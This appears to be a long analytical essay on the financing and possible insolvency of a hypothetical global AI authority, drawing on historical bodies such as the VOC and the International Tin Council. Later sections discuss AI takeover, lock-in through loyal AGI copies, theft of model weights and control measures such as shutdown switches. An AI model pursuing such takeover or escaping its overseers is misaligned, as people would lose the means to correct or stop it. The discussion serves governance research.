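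By then others had taken over much of the council's work. An association of producing countries had been limiting exports since 1987, and governments were setting up a study group to collect statistics on tin. In April 1989 the tin price was back at 93 per cent of its pre-crash level, though it fell again later that year.

### How international organizations usually end

International organizations close more often than many people assume. Of 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had closed by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them closed within two decades of their founding. Wars and political upheavals ended many of them. Governments dissolved others, let their treaties expire or replaced them with new organizations. Some gradually stopped operating because they lacked money or were no longer needed.

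International organizations with worldwide membership and several functions have tended to last longer than others. The Tin Council had members on several continents but a single narrow purpose, and it still lasted 34 years. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identifies only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815, a much lower death rate than that of minor ones.

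The statistical study *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organization's risk of death also rises with the share of members that leave. But the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival, and many of these states later return, often after reforms. This does not show that their departure helps, since powerful states may be more willing to leave organizations that can survive without them.

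Commercial debt very rarely brings down an international organization. Mallory describes the Tin Council as the first that commercial creditors had forced to stop work. The closest parallel he mentions is the Cocoa Agreement, another scheme to support a commodity price, which ran out of money in 1988 and whose members did not rescue it. But most international organizations are funded mainly by members' contributions and have few commercial lenders who could close them. The rarity of such closures is therefore weak evidence that an organization with large commercial debts would be safe.

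### The United Nations short of cash

Bodies that depend on contributions can run out of money too, but their members usually decide what happens next. In the early 1960s some members refused to pay for a UN peacekeeping force, and the UN covered the gap by selling $200 million of bonds, half of them to the United States. In the 1980s UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, lost 30 per cent of its income when the United States and Britain left, and had to reorganize.

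The UN's current shortage is more serious. On 1 July 2026 its finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that it would have no cash after August, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). Only 119 of its 193 members had paid their dues for the year. The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, and China owed about $430 million for 2026. Together these debts equalled 70 per cent of the $3.45 billion regular budget, which was already 7 per cent smaller than the previous year's.

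A UN rule had made the shortage worse by requiring the organisation to return unspent budget money to its members, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. The General Assembly suspended this rule on 30 June, but Ramanathan still expected to have to stop other payments to hold the annual meeting of world leaders in September. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had warned in June that the shortage threatened peacekeeping, humanitarian aid and development programmes. Voluntary contributions from important donors were also falling at the time.

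The UN was illiquid in the sense used for the VOC in 1781, but its debtors were its own members, who could end the shortage by paying what they owed. The Tin Council would still have held overpriced tin if its members had paid every contribution due. The UN's shortage also did not begin with banks calling in loans. The UN can keep going for some time by cutting programmes and delaying payments, but it does less and less of its work.

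This also gives the largest contributors a lot of power. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports that the United States intended to pay part of what it owed, in a year when the UN's secretary-general had warned of "imminent financial collapse". If all that money went to the regular budget, it would cover about two and a half months of spending.

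## How a global AI authority could pay for itself

No global AI authority exists. As of late 2026, no international body could license an AI developer, stop a company from training a model or run an advanced model of its own, and the UN was still asking its members to begin discussions. Any account of how such an authority could pay for itself therefore has to rely on proposals and the finances of existing organizations.

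### Where the talks stood in late 2026

China has gone furthest in founding a new organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* that China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members. The ministry describes the organization's work as practical cooperation and help for developing countries, which is very different from licensing.

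A mostly Western group wants something closer to an inspectorate. On 21 September, the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to set norms and constraints (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). The United States did not join the September call (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). That month, President Trump had a group of executives sign an agreement mainly about self-regulation, though *UN chief calls for independent oversight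 of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives no further terms.

The Paris Call of 9 November, signed by governments and companies, set no binding limits. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and to build ways of shutting down their own models, according to the text on the Dutch government's page, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories also agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch page lists nine states and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies the day after the meeting, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

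Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

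A year looks optimistic. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, governments might create an authority in a hurry and adopt whatever financial plan was available. The September statement and the Paris Call wouldn't help, since neither includes a budget or a source of income.

### What an authority would cost

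The cost of a global AI authority depends mostly on what it does. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates the cost of an AI body by function, based on the budgets of 20 existing international organizations. The table gives its cost estimates for three functions, along with the income each might earn.

| What the body would do | Curl's estimate (million dollars a year) | What it could charge for |
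|---|---|---|
| Advise governments on the science | 5–50 | Reports and standards |
| Inspect and license developers | 50–500 | Audits and licences, or a levy on sales |
| Carry out joint AI research | 1,000–10,000 | Access to its models |

The estimates are two years old and rough, with each range spanning a factor of ten, but they are still useful for showing which kind of authority could plausibly cover its own costs.

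An advisory body is cheap to run but has little to sell. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, runs on about $10 million a year because its experts work as volunteers. Curl doubts that AI experts could also work as volunteers, since they would have to update their reports much more often. Selling documents can cover part of the budget. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on its standards, and the UN's telecommunications agency expected about a fifth of its 2024 budget to come from publications, filing fees and similar charges. Members would have to pay the rest, but the sum is small enough that it would hardly burden them.

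An inspectorate could charge the companies it inspects. Curl suggests that member states pass laws requiring all leading AI companies to buy audits from the authority. He counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own large models and assumes a fee of about $200,000 each. These fees would raise $9 million a year, which he rounds to $10 million. That would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the cheapest inspectorate in his range and about 2 per cent of the cost of the most expensive.

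The fee could be much higher. To raise $50 million from 45 companies, the authority would have to charge each $1.1 million, half of what Curl says an average listed American company spends on complying with financial reporting law. To raise $500 million, it would have to charge each $11 million. The largest developers could easily afford that, but it might bankrupt a small one. Charging in proportion to revenue would avoid that problem.

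Money may not be the main obstacle to an inspectorate. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development. Curl is more worried about politics. He asks why the few countries that control the supply of AI chips would defer to an international body when they can set standards and export controls among themselves.

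Joint research costs far more, and Curl's range covers only modest projects. He thought an international project might not be able to match the computing power of private companies, and preferred the narrower goal of paying for academic research or safety work. An authority that wanted to build the world's most advanced AI would need a budget far above his range.

### Forethought's plan for a project that builds AGI

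The most detailed financing plan for such a project is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought. The note comes with a draft treaty and describes many of its own specifics as probably wrong. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

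Forethought's plan is based on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members contributed unequal shares of its capital, and it earned income by selling satellite capacity. Under the plan, governments would buy shares in a project that hired one or more AI companies to build AGI. The project would own the resulting models, sell access to them and divide the profits among its shareholders.

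The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that stay outside but agree not to train frontier models, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as the project needed money for each training run.

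Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If every paying shareholder paid the same price per share, they would split the cost of one such run as follows.

| Shareholders | Share of equity (per cent) | Payment towards $1 trillion (billion dollars, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 578 |
| Eight other founding members | 15 | 167 |
| Non-members in good standing | 10 | 0 |
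| Later investors | 23 | 256 |

Selling shares in stages addresses a weakness that hurt the VOC, whose share capital never grew. But the project can sell the 23 per cent only once. After that, it would have to fund itself from sales revenue, borrow, or issue more shares, which would dilute its members' stakes.

The project would also have extensive legal power over its competitors. Members would promise not to train any model above a set amount of computation without its approval, and countries that refused to cooperate would lose access to AI-related trade. The project would therefore license an industry in which it was the largest firm, combining monopoly and public power much as the VOC did.

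Each member's share of the votes depends on how much money it contributes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67 per cent, just over that threshold. The budget is not listed as a major decision.

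That balance could shift as the shares sold, because companies and individuals would have no vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the authority counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country. Forethought's summary of the plan adds a second safeguard, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but its draft treaty text leaves this out, so anyone using the draft would need to add it.

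### A levy on AI companies

An authority could raise money through a levy on AI companies without building anything itself. In his review of recent AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. That figure projects their rate of income at the time over a full year, so they had not necessarily earned that much in the previous twelve months. A 10 per cent levy on revenue at that rate would raise $10 billion a year.

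| Levy on $100 billion | Yearly yield (million dollars) | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 10 | Curl's estimate for audit fees |
| 0.05 per cent | 50 | His lowest estimate for an inspectorate |
| 0.13 per cent | 132 | The budget he gives for Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models |
| 0.5 per cent | 500 | His highest estimate for an inspectorate |
| 3.45 per cent | 3,450 | The UN's regular budget for 2026 |
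| 10 per cent | 10,000 | His highest estimate for joint research |

A levy suits an inspectorate, though 10 per cent is far more than one would need. One year's yield would pay for the most expensive inspectorate in Curl's range for twenty years. But the same levy would take a century to pay for one trillion-dollar training run, so a body that builds AI, such as Forethought's project, needs investors.

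The rate matters to the companies as well, because they would owe a levy on revenue even if they made no profit. A developer that makes 8 cents of profit on every dollar of revenue would lose money under a 10 per cent levy unless it raised its prices, and then any competitor outside the scheme could undercut it. A levy of half a per cent would leave it with 7.5 cents, so it would have little need to raise its prices.

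Collecting the money is harder than setting the rate. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and an international body cannot tax them unless a government makes them pay. If the levy depended on an American law, the authority would be financially independent of every country except the United States, because Congress could repeal the law.

Other countries could instead charge the levy on sales in their own markets. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call in return for market access, and a levy could be another condition. If participating countries accounted for 30 per cent of the two companies' revenue, a levy of half a per cent on those sales would raise $150 million, three times Curl's lowest estimate. But if national treasuries collected the money, any of them could withhold it. To be independent, the authority would need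 companies to pay the levy to it directly, as a condition of their licences.

A levy would also give the inspectors a stake in the industry's growth. If the authority withdrew a model that brought in a fifth of the $100 billion, it would lose $2 billion a year under a 10 per cent levy and $100 million under a half per cent levy, which is a fifth of its income in either case. A fixed audit fee avoids this problem because the company pays whether the model passes or fails, but it may tempt the authority to order more audits than it needs. A sensible design might combine the two, or let the authority keep a reserve large enough to cover the income it would lose by withdrawing a model.

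### Why designers want independent income

An AI authority will have to make decisions that annoy powerful members, and members who fund it can punish it for those decisions. Curl thinks this is especially likely because of the rivalry between the United States and China. Almost any important ruling on advanced AI would seem to favour one of them.

His main example is the World Health Organization, which gets more than three quarters of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers believed it was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing China's money. The evidence for that motive is thin, since the organization also had to weigh uncertain medical reports. But an inspectorate that relied on voluntary contributions would face the same suspicion whenever it hesitated, and the suspicion alone could ruin its authority.

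Suppose an inspectorate costs $500 million a year and one member provides a quarter of it. If the inspectors refuse a licence to that member's leading company and the member stops paying, the inspectorate loses $125 million, probably in the middle of its dispute with the company. It might then have to dismiss the specialists who would defend the decision. Because the inspectors could foresee this, they might grant the licence even if the member never threatens to withhold money.

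Curl proposes compulsory contributions from members, supplemented by fees, so that the authority could still do its core work if all voluntary funding disappeared. He doesn't want it to rely entirely on its own income, which he thinks rarely covers everything. But much of the money missing in the UN's 2026 cash shortage was compulsory, which suggests that such contributions are less reliable than his plan assumes. This is a stronger argument for fees or a levy than Curl offers.

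Independent income would also help poorer members. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, the physics laboratory CERN suspended the country's membership fees so that Greece would not have to choose between leaving CERN and closing its own research institutes. An organization can suspend a member's fees only if it has money from elsewhere. If members' payments mattered less, there would also be less reason to give the largest payers the most votes.

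### Why critics fear it

Refusing to pay is one of the few ways a single government can restrain an international body without winning a majority, getting a court ruling or proving misconduct. If an authority had its own income, a member government that wanted to change the authority's behaviour would have to persuade other members, who might not agree if they were benefiting from that behaviour.

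The history of chartered companies supports this fear. The States General hardly interfered in how the VOC governed in Asia while the company covered its own costs. Holland and the British Parliament had legal powers over their companies, but they gained control in practice only when the companies ran short of money.

The argument is strongest against an authority that builds AI. Forethought's project would have a monopoly on the world's most valuable technology and its own income from selling it. Once the members had paid for their shares, they would have no yearly contribution to withhold. The smaller founders would have the least protection, because the United States could pass the budget on its own. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among its main worries about a centralized project.

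Forethought would rely on physical controls instead. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Where technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures could stop a takeover more quickly than a budget dispute could. They are much less useful for ordinary disagreements, because a government that only wanted the authority to be cheaper or more honest would be unlikely to shut down every data centre. A country whose hospitals and businesses ran on the project's models might hesitate to shut it down even in an emergency.

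The plan would also give almost every country a financial reason to keep the project going. If the project made $100 billion a year in profit and 150 outside countries qualified for the reserved shares, the half of those shares divided equally would pay each country about $33 million a year. That payment might make these countries as easy to win over as the Dutch towns that backed the VOC's charter in return for directors' seats.

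But very few governments can put real pressure on the authority by withholding money. A country that provides a thousandth of the budget can refuse to pay with little effect, while the United States or China can cause a crisis. Financial dependence therefore protects the largest contributors from the authority, including any whose companies it most needs to inspect, and does little for everybody else. Those contributors can also withhold money to punish good decisions as easily as bad ones. Unfortunately, their power makes independent funding hard to negotiate, because the governments that would lose the most influence are the ones whose consent matters most.

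An expiry date on the authority's income would let members keep some control without letting any one of them act alone. For example, members could approve a levy for five years, and the authority would lose it unless a majority voted to renew. They could also cap its reserves and have it return any excess. Without a cap, a $500 million inspectorate with a 10 per cent levy would save $9.5 billion in its first year, enough to run for another nineteen years, so losing the levy would put little pressure on it. Forethought's draft has a weaker provision, under which the arrangement is interim and members should replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not specify what happens if they fail to agree, and the VOC's charter shows how easily renewal can become routine.

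The case for independence seems stronger for an inspectorate than for a project that builds and sells AGI. An inspectorate needs to be able to offend its members, it costs little, and a levy of half a per cent with a capped reserve would not make it rich. An AGI project would need far less protection from its members, since it could refuse to supply them, and they would need more control over it than shareholders usually get.

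## Could insolvency end such an authority?

Governments that could not starve a self-financing authority of contributions might still hope that it would run out of money on its own. For insolvency to end it, five things would have to be true:

1. Somebody can cut off its income.
2. The people it owes can force it to stop or change hands.
3. Nobody chooses to rescue it.
4. Somebody stronger can take it over.
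5. The takeover ends its powers instead of passing them to a new owner.

The table compares these premises with what happened to the three chartered companies and the Tin Council.

| Premise | VOC | Dutch West India Company | English East India Company | International Tin Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income cut off | Yes, by war from 1780 | Yes, gradually, as it lost Brazil and later its slave-trade monopoly | Only partly, since its ships kept arriving in 1772 | Yes, when the banks froze its credit |
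| Creditors force the issue | They tried, but Holland suspended repayment | Partly, through years of bargaining before 1674 | Yes, missed payments drove it to Parliament | Yes, though no English court would wind it up |
| No rescue | No, Holland supported it for over a decade | True in 1674, false in 1791 | No, Parliament lent it £1.4 million | Yes |
| A stronger party takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though its members could have |
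| Powers end | No, the state kept them | No, a new company and then the state kept them | No, the Crown kept them | Yes, but without a takeover |

None of the four bodies satisfies all five premises. Each of the companies was under a stronger state that wanted its powers. The Tin Council's power over the tin price disappeared, but only because nobody wanted to pay to keep it. A government willing to take on an insolvent authority's debts will usually want to use what the authority controls, so the last two premises are hard to satisfy together. An authority is more likely to end if nobody thinks it is worth taking over.

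Four cases are a small sample, and all four bodies ran out of money. The cases are evidence of what happens to such bodies after a default, but not of how often self-financing bodies default.

### An authority that only inspects

Governments could easily cut off the income of an inspectorate funded by a levy, since it would depend on national laws to make companies pay. But it would owe very little. Its main costs would be salaries and offices, and it would own nothing that a lender would want to seize. If its income stopped, it would lose staff and inspect less, but no creditor would have much reason to close it.

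Such a body can last a long time without enough money. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) supervises the satellite company Intelsat, which was an intergovernmental organization until 2001. According to *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), published by ITSO, the organization kept functioning through periods without the necessary funding, though with obvious limits on what it could do.

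A rescue would also be cheap. Curl's lowest estimate for an inspectorate is $50 million a year, which a rich government or a large AI company could pay alone. The rescuer would gain influence over the inspections, much as Holland gained a say in the VOC. A rescue by a company that the authority was supposed to inspect might be worse than closing the authority.

An inspectorate's powers could end, because they would exist only in its members' laws. Refusing a licence would stop a company from training a model only if national courts and police enforced the refusal. Anyone who took over the inspectorate would get its files and some trained staff, but could not license anyone without the members' support. The members could therefore end its powers by ceasing to enforce its decisions. Insolvency might give them an excuse, but they could do this even if the inspectorate had years of savings.

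### An authority that runs advanced AI

An authority that sold access to its own models would be harder to cut off financially. Its customers could leave only if they had another supplier, and Forethought's proposed project would have a monopoly on frontier training. A war or a trade embargo could still interrupt its sales, as war interrupted the VOC's.

The authority's investors could not easily force it to close either. In Forethought's plan they hold shares, and shareholders cannot ask for their money back. Lenders could demand repayment if the authority borrowed to pay for later training runs, and they would probably want its chips as security. The most dangerous creditors might be the electricity companies, because a data centre stops working as soon as it loses power.

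If the authority's models ran hospitals, payments and power grids in many countries, several governments would have strong reasons to rescue it. Even if they disagreed about who was at fault, each would only have to decide that a rescue would cost less than losing the service. Holland came to guarantee the VOC's bonds by the same reasoning.

It is less certain that anyone stronger than the authority would exist. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if its models improved fast enough to give it a decisive lead. A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government starts with far more force and can take control of it. A project run by a group of governments has no stronger government above it. It could also include every country that makes essential parts for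 advanced chips, which would leave outsiders few ways to threaten it. Forethought calls these ideas speculative, since nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be.

If somebody took over the authority, its powers would almost certainly survive. The Dutch state needed an army and decades of credit to get more out of Java than the VOC had. A government that seized working models and the chips to run them would get a trained workforce it could start using within days.

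### How long savings would last

Even an authority that could run out of money might take a long time to do so. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year and spends $4 billion. After five years it has saved $30 billion. If its income then stops, it can keep spending at the same rate for seven and a half years. The VOC, by contrast, had no reserve in 1780 and stopped repaying its lenders within two months of the start of the war.

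The number of years an authority can last without income is the number of years it spent saving, multiplied by (income − costs) ÷ costs. An authority with lower costs saves faster and then spends its savings more slowly. With the same income, five years of saving would pay for twenty more years if costs were $2 billion, but only fifteen months if they were $8 billion.

The authority could also cut its costs after losing its income. The table shows how many years reserves of different sizes would last. The $4 billion reserve equals one year of its original costs, and the $60 billion reserve is what ten years of saving would produce.

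| Reserve when income stops | Costs of $1 billion a year | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 4 years | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| $30 billion | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| $60 billion | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |

These figures leave out interest. If the savings earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, $30 billion would cover costs of $4 billion a year for about eight and a half years. If the authority could cut its annual costs to $900 million, the interest would cover them indefinitely. To cover the full $4 billion from interest, it would need about $133 billion, which it could save in about seventeen years. Curl mentions that the US Federal Reserve already pays its costs from interest on the assets it owns.

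But the authority would have to keep its $30 billion reserve in some countries' banks and bonds. In a dispute with its most powerful members, the location of the reserve might matter more than its size. The governments that cut off the authority's income could probably freeze much of the reserve on the same day, unless it was held in countries that took the authority's side.

### The lock-in argument

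Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could let an institution last indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). They call a feature of the future locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. An institution could keep changing its rules and still meet this definition, as long as far fewer outcomes remained possible.

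In MacAskill's version, a government, company or coalition that dominates the world wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It puts this AGI in charge, or builds every police and military AI to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings on unclear points. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

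*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that a regime could use the same method to keep its AI workforce loyal, by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing its workers with fresh copies.

The rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the leaders would have ruled for 1,270 years after seven of them.

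However, small risks add up over that many periods. Leaders with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period would have only a 48 per cent chance of surviving all seven, and would almost certainly fall eventually if the risk stayed the same. If the risk halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2½ and so on, their chance of lasting forever would be about 81 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether AI would keep reducing the risks to the leaders' rule faster than new dangers appeared. MacAskill expects this because AI would improve prediction and prevent rebellion, and new inventions would eventually become rare.

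It also depends on somebody being able to give an AGI a goal and be sure that the AGI keeps it, which nobody can do reliably yet. An authority that tried and failed might lose control of its own models, which would not return any power to its members.

Even an authority that did not last forever could use AI to make insolvency much less of a threat. AI workers would reduce its costs, and if they cut its spending from $4 billion a year to $1 billion, its $30 billion would last thirty years. It would also owe less to employees who could refuse to work. Unlike the VOC's officials and hired soldiers on Ceylon, a workforce of AI copies would have no pensions to protect and no other employer to join.

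Controlling the supply of advanced chips would protect the authority's income, because customers could not buy them elsewhere. A government would also be more likely to rescue the authority, because it could not quickly replace it.

If no power existed outside the authority, it could not lose its assets to a foreign rival, as the VOC lost its ships and then its territories to Britain. The Dutch revolution that removed the VOC's directors also depended on an outside army. Only one of the authority's own members or its staff could take it over. They would know how to use its models and chips, and would probably want to keep them.

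### What it would still depend on

If these arguments are right, money would matter less to the authority, but it would still need electricity, machinery and people. Its members could try to close it by withholding those instead.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) measures this kind of leverage as the fraction of its output an AI would lose without human help, plus the fraction people could make it lose in a conflict. According to the paper, with an AI that did not care about them, people could remain at least as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage was greater than the share of resources they needed.

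Suppose people need 25 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without them and another 10 per cent in a conflict, their leverage is 40 per cent and an acceptable bargain is possible. If better robots reduce the AI's dependence to 10 per cent, people's leverage falls to 20 per cent and no acceptable bargain is possible. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other side of the bargain, so the same reasoning applies to members facing an authority with an AI workforce.

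Chip factories are the members' most obvious source of leverage. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or semi-essential parts of the supply chain, and that others would need a long time to build replacements. But an embargo on new chips would only stop the authority from growing, because the chips it already had could keep working for years, perhaps longer than its savings would last. Cutting off its electricity would work much faster, though host countries would have to do it before the authority built its own power stations.

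A country's bargaining power also depends on how many others can supply the same thing. In Mohseni's model, identical suppliers undercut one another until none has any bargaining power, however much the AI needs what they sell. A country with the only factory for an essential machine could make demands, while one of ten countries with spare electricity could not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* advises spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which stops any one country from seizing everything. The drawback is that no single country could shut everything down either.

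Experts disagree widely about how long AI will need people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. AI systems would have to use robots to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair everything that broke.

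The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued against Cotra in a published debate (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). His median estimate is that AI will stop needing humans in 50 years, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance of that happening within 20. He thinks humanoid robots lack good enough hands and break down too often. He also argues that much of what chip workers know is not written down, so if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it would be profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

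By the earlier calculation, if the authority began saving in 2028 and lost its income in 2033, its $30 billion would last until mid-2040. On Cotra's forecast, AI would probably be self-sufficient by then, so running out of money might no longer matter. On Lee's median forecast, the authority would still need human workers until the 2070s and would have to find some way to pay them.

But dependence gives people leverage only if they are willing to use it. Planned Obsolescence notes that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work. An authority could do this more easily, because it could offer its workers wages and its host countries cheap services. Coffee growing was compulsory on Java for generations, although every government there depended on the growers.

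Members could also withdraw their recognition by leaving the treaty, cancelling the authority's legal immunity and no longer enforcing its licences. An inspectorate could not survive if enough important members did this together. An authority that ran AI would lose its legal monopoly but keep its models and data centres, unless the host countries sent police to take them. The Company's council at the Cape refused to obey the exiled stadholder in 1795, and the colony fell only after British troops landed.

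These replies make it more plausible that members could close an authority in its early years, but they do little to support the insolvency argument. A host country that can switch off the power can do so whether or not the authority has money. Intelsat, the model for Forethought's project, ended as a public body while its business was still valuable. Its members received returns on their investment, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, but it stopped being an intergovernmental body in 2001 because the US Congress had mandated its privatization as private satellites and undersea cables multiplied.

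### What a disorderly failure could do

An authority running out of money could do harm before it closed. It might sell access to a model it had been holding back as unsafe, or dismiss safety testers because they brought in no income. When money was short, the Tin Council's manager signed more forward contracts, and the VOC secretly paid a firm to support prices at its auctions.

The failure of an inspectorate would mainly leave a gap in supervision. Companies could train new models without inspection until governments agreed on a replacement, and each company would have a reason to hurry. Somebody would also have to protect the inspectorate's files, which might describe weaknesses in every leading developer's models and security. The Dutch government waited five years for the papers of the VOC's old supervisory commissions.

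The failure of an authority that ran AI could be far worse. Forethought's plan would put half of the computing power in the United States and the other half in the other founding countries. If the authority collapsed, each government could seize the machines on its territory, and the United States would probably have the largest share. The companies that built the models under contract would employ the people who knew how to run them. Lenders that had taken chips as security might sell them to the highest bidder.

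The models would be harder to divide. Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the stored copies, so the other eight could recover them without the United States, though it could not recover them alone. Encryption gives less protection to models that are already running, so a government that seized a working data centre might get the models as well as the computers. Every founder would know this, and each would have a reason to act first, even if all of them preferred an orderly closure.

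Unpaid employees are another danger, because they could copy the AI's model weights and sell them for more than a lifetime's salary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed response plans for crises including stolen weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. The authority should have a separate plan for a sudden loss of funding, because such a loss could cause all three.

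The authority's customers would suffer even if nobody stole anything. Curl uses the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one company's faulty software update disrupted businesses around the world, to show how much can depend on a single supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within hours, but a bankrupt authority might have nobody left to restore its service.

Insolvency is a poor safeguard against an authority that runs AI. Savings would delay insolvency, and the authority's failure would do more damage the more the world depended on it.

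### Designing an end in advance

Members could instead decide at the beginning how the authority would end, most simply by giving it a charter that expires. Forethought suggests that major new institutions should need fresh approval after a fixed period, such as 20 years, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964. Its members started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and those took effect in 1973. The temporary terms made countries other than the United States more willing to join.

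The VOC's history shows how an expiry date can fail. Its charter expired repeatedly, but too many towns had an interest in renewing it. An AI authority could also become much stronger between renewals. Mohseni advises fixing binding terms while people can still stop the AI's development, because later terms will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Forethought mentions one possible remedy, an expiry date measured in computation instead of years. If the authority expanded its computing power tenfold, it would reach that date in a tenth of the time. Somebody outside the authority would still need to measure its computing and enforce the expiry.

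The treaty could also forbid the authority to borrow. Lenders would then have no claim on its chips, and members would not face the pressure Holland faced to protect guaranteed bonds. The ban would have to cover unpaid bills and contracts for future purchases, because the Tin Council built up huge liabilities through forward contracts. But an authority without debts cannot become insolvent, and it might keep working even when short of money, as ITSO did. A borrowing ban would therefore make failure less harmful, but also make insolvency even less likely to end the authority.

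A cap on reserves would make a loss of income matter sooner. With a cap of $4 billion and unchanged costs, the authority in the earlier example would last one year instead of seven and a half. Deciding what counts as a reserve would be difficult, because an authority could spend its yearly surplus of $6 billion on chips and power stations. After five years it would have no excess cash, but it would own $30 billion of equipment that made it harder to close. Members would therefore need to cap its computing power as well. A low cap would also expose an inspectorate to any government that could interrupt its income for a few months, so such a cap is better suited to an authority that runs AI than to an inspectorate.

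Members could let the authority collect its own income but vote each year on how much it may spend. This would restore some of the control they lose when it stops needing contributions. But an inspectorate would again have to worry about upsetting its members, which is Curl's objection to voluntary contributions. The effect also depends heavily on what happens when members cannot agree on a budget. If last year's budget continues, one angry government cannot close the authority, but members who want to close it need a majority. If spending stops, a determined minority can halt the authority's work. An inspectorate should probably keep its old budget for a few years, while a project building AGI should have to stop new training until its members agree.

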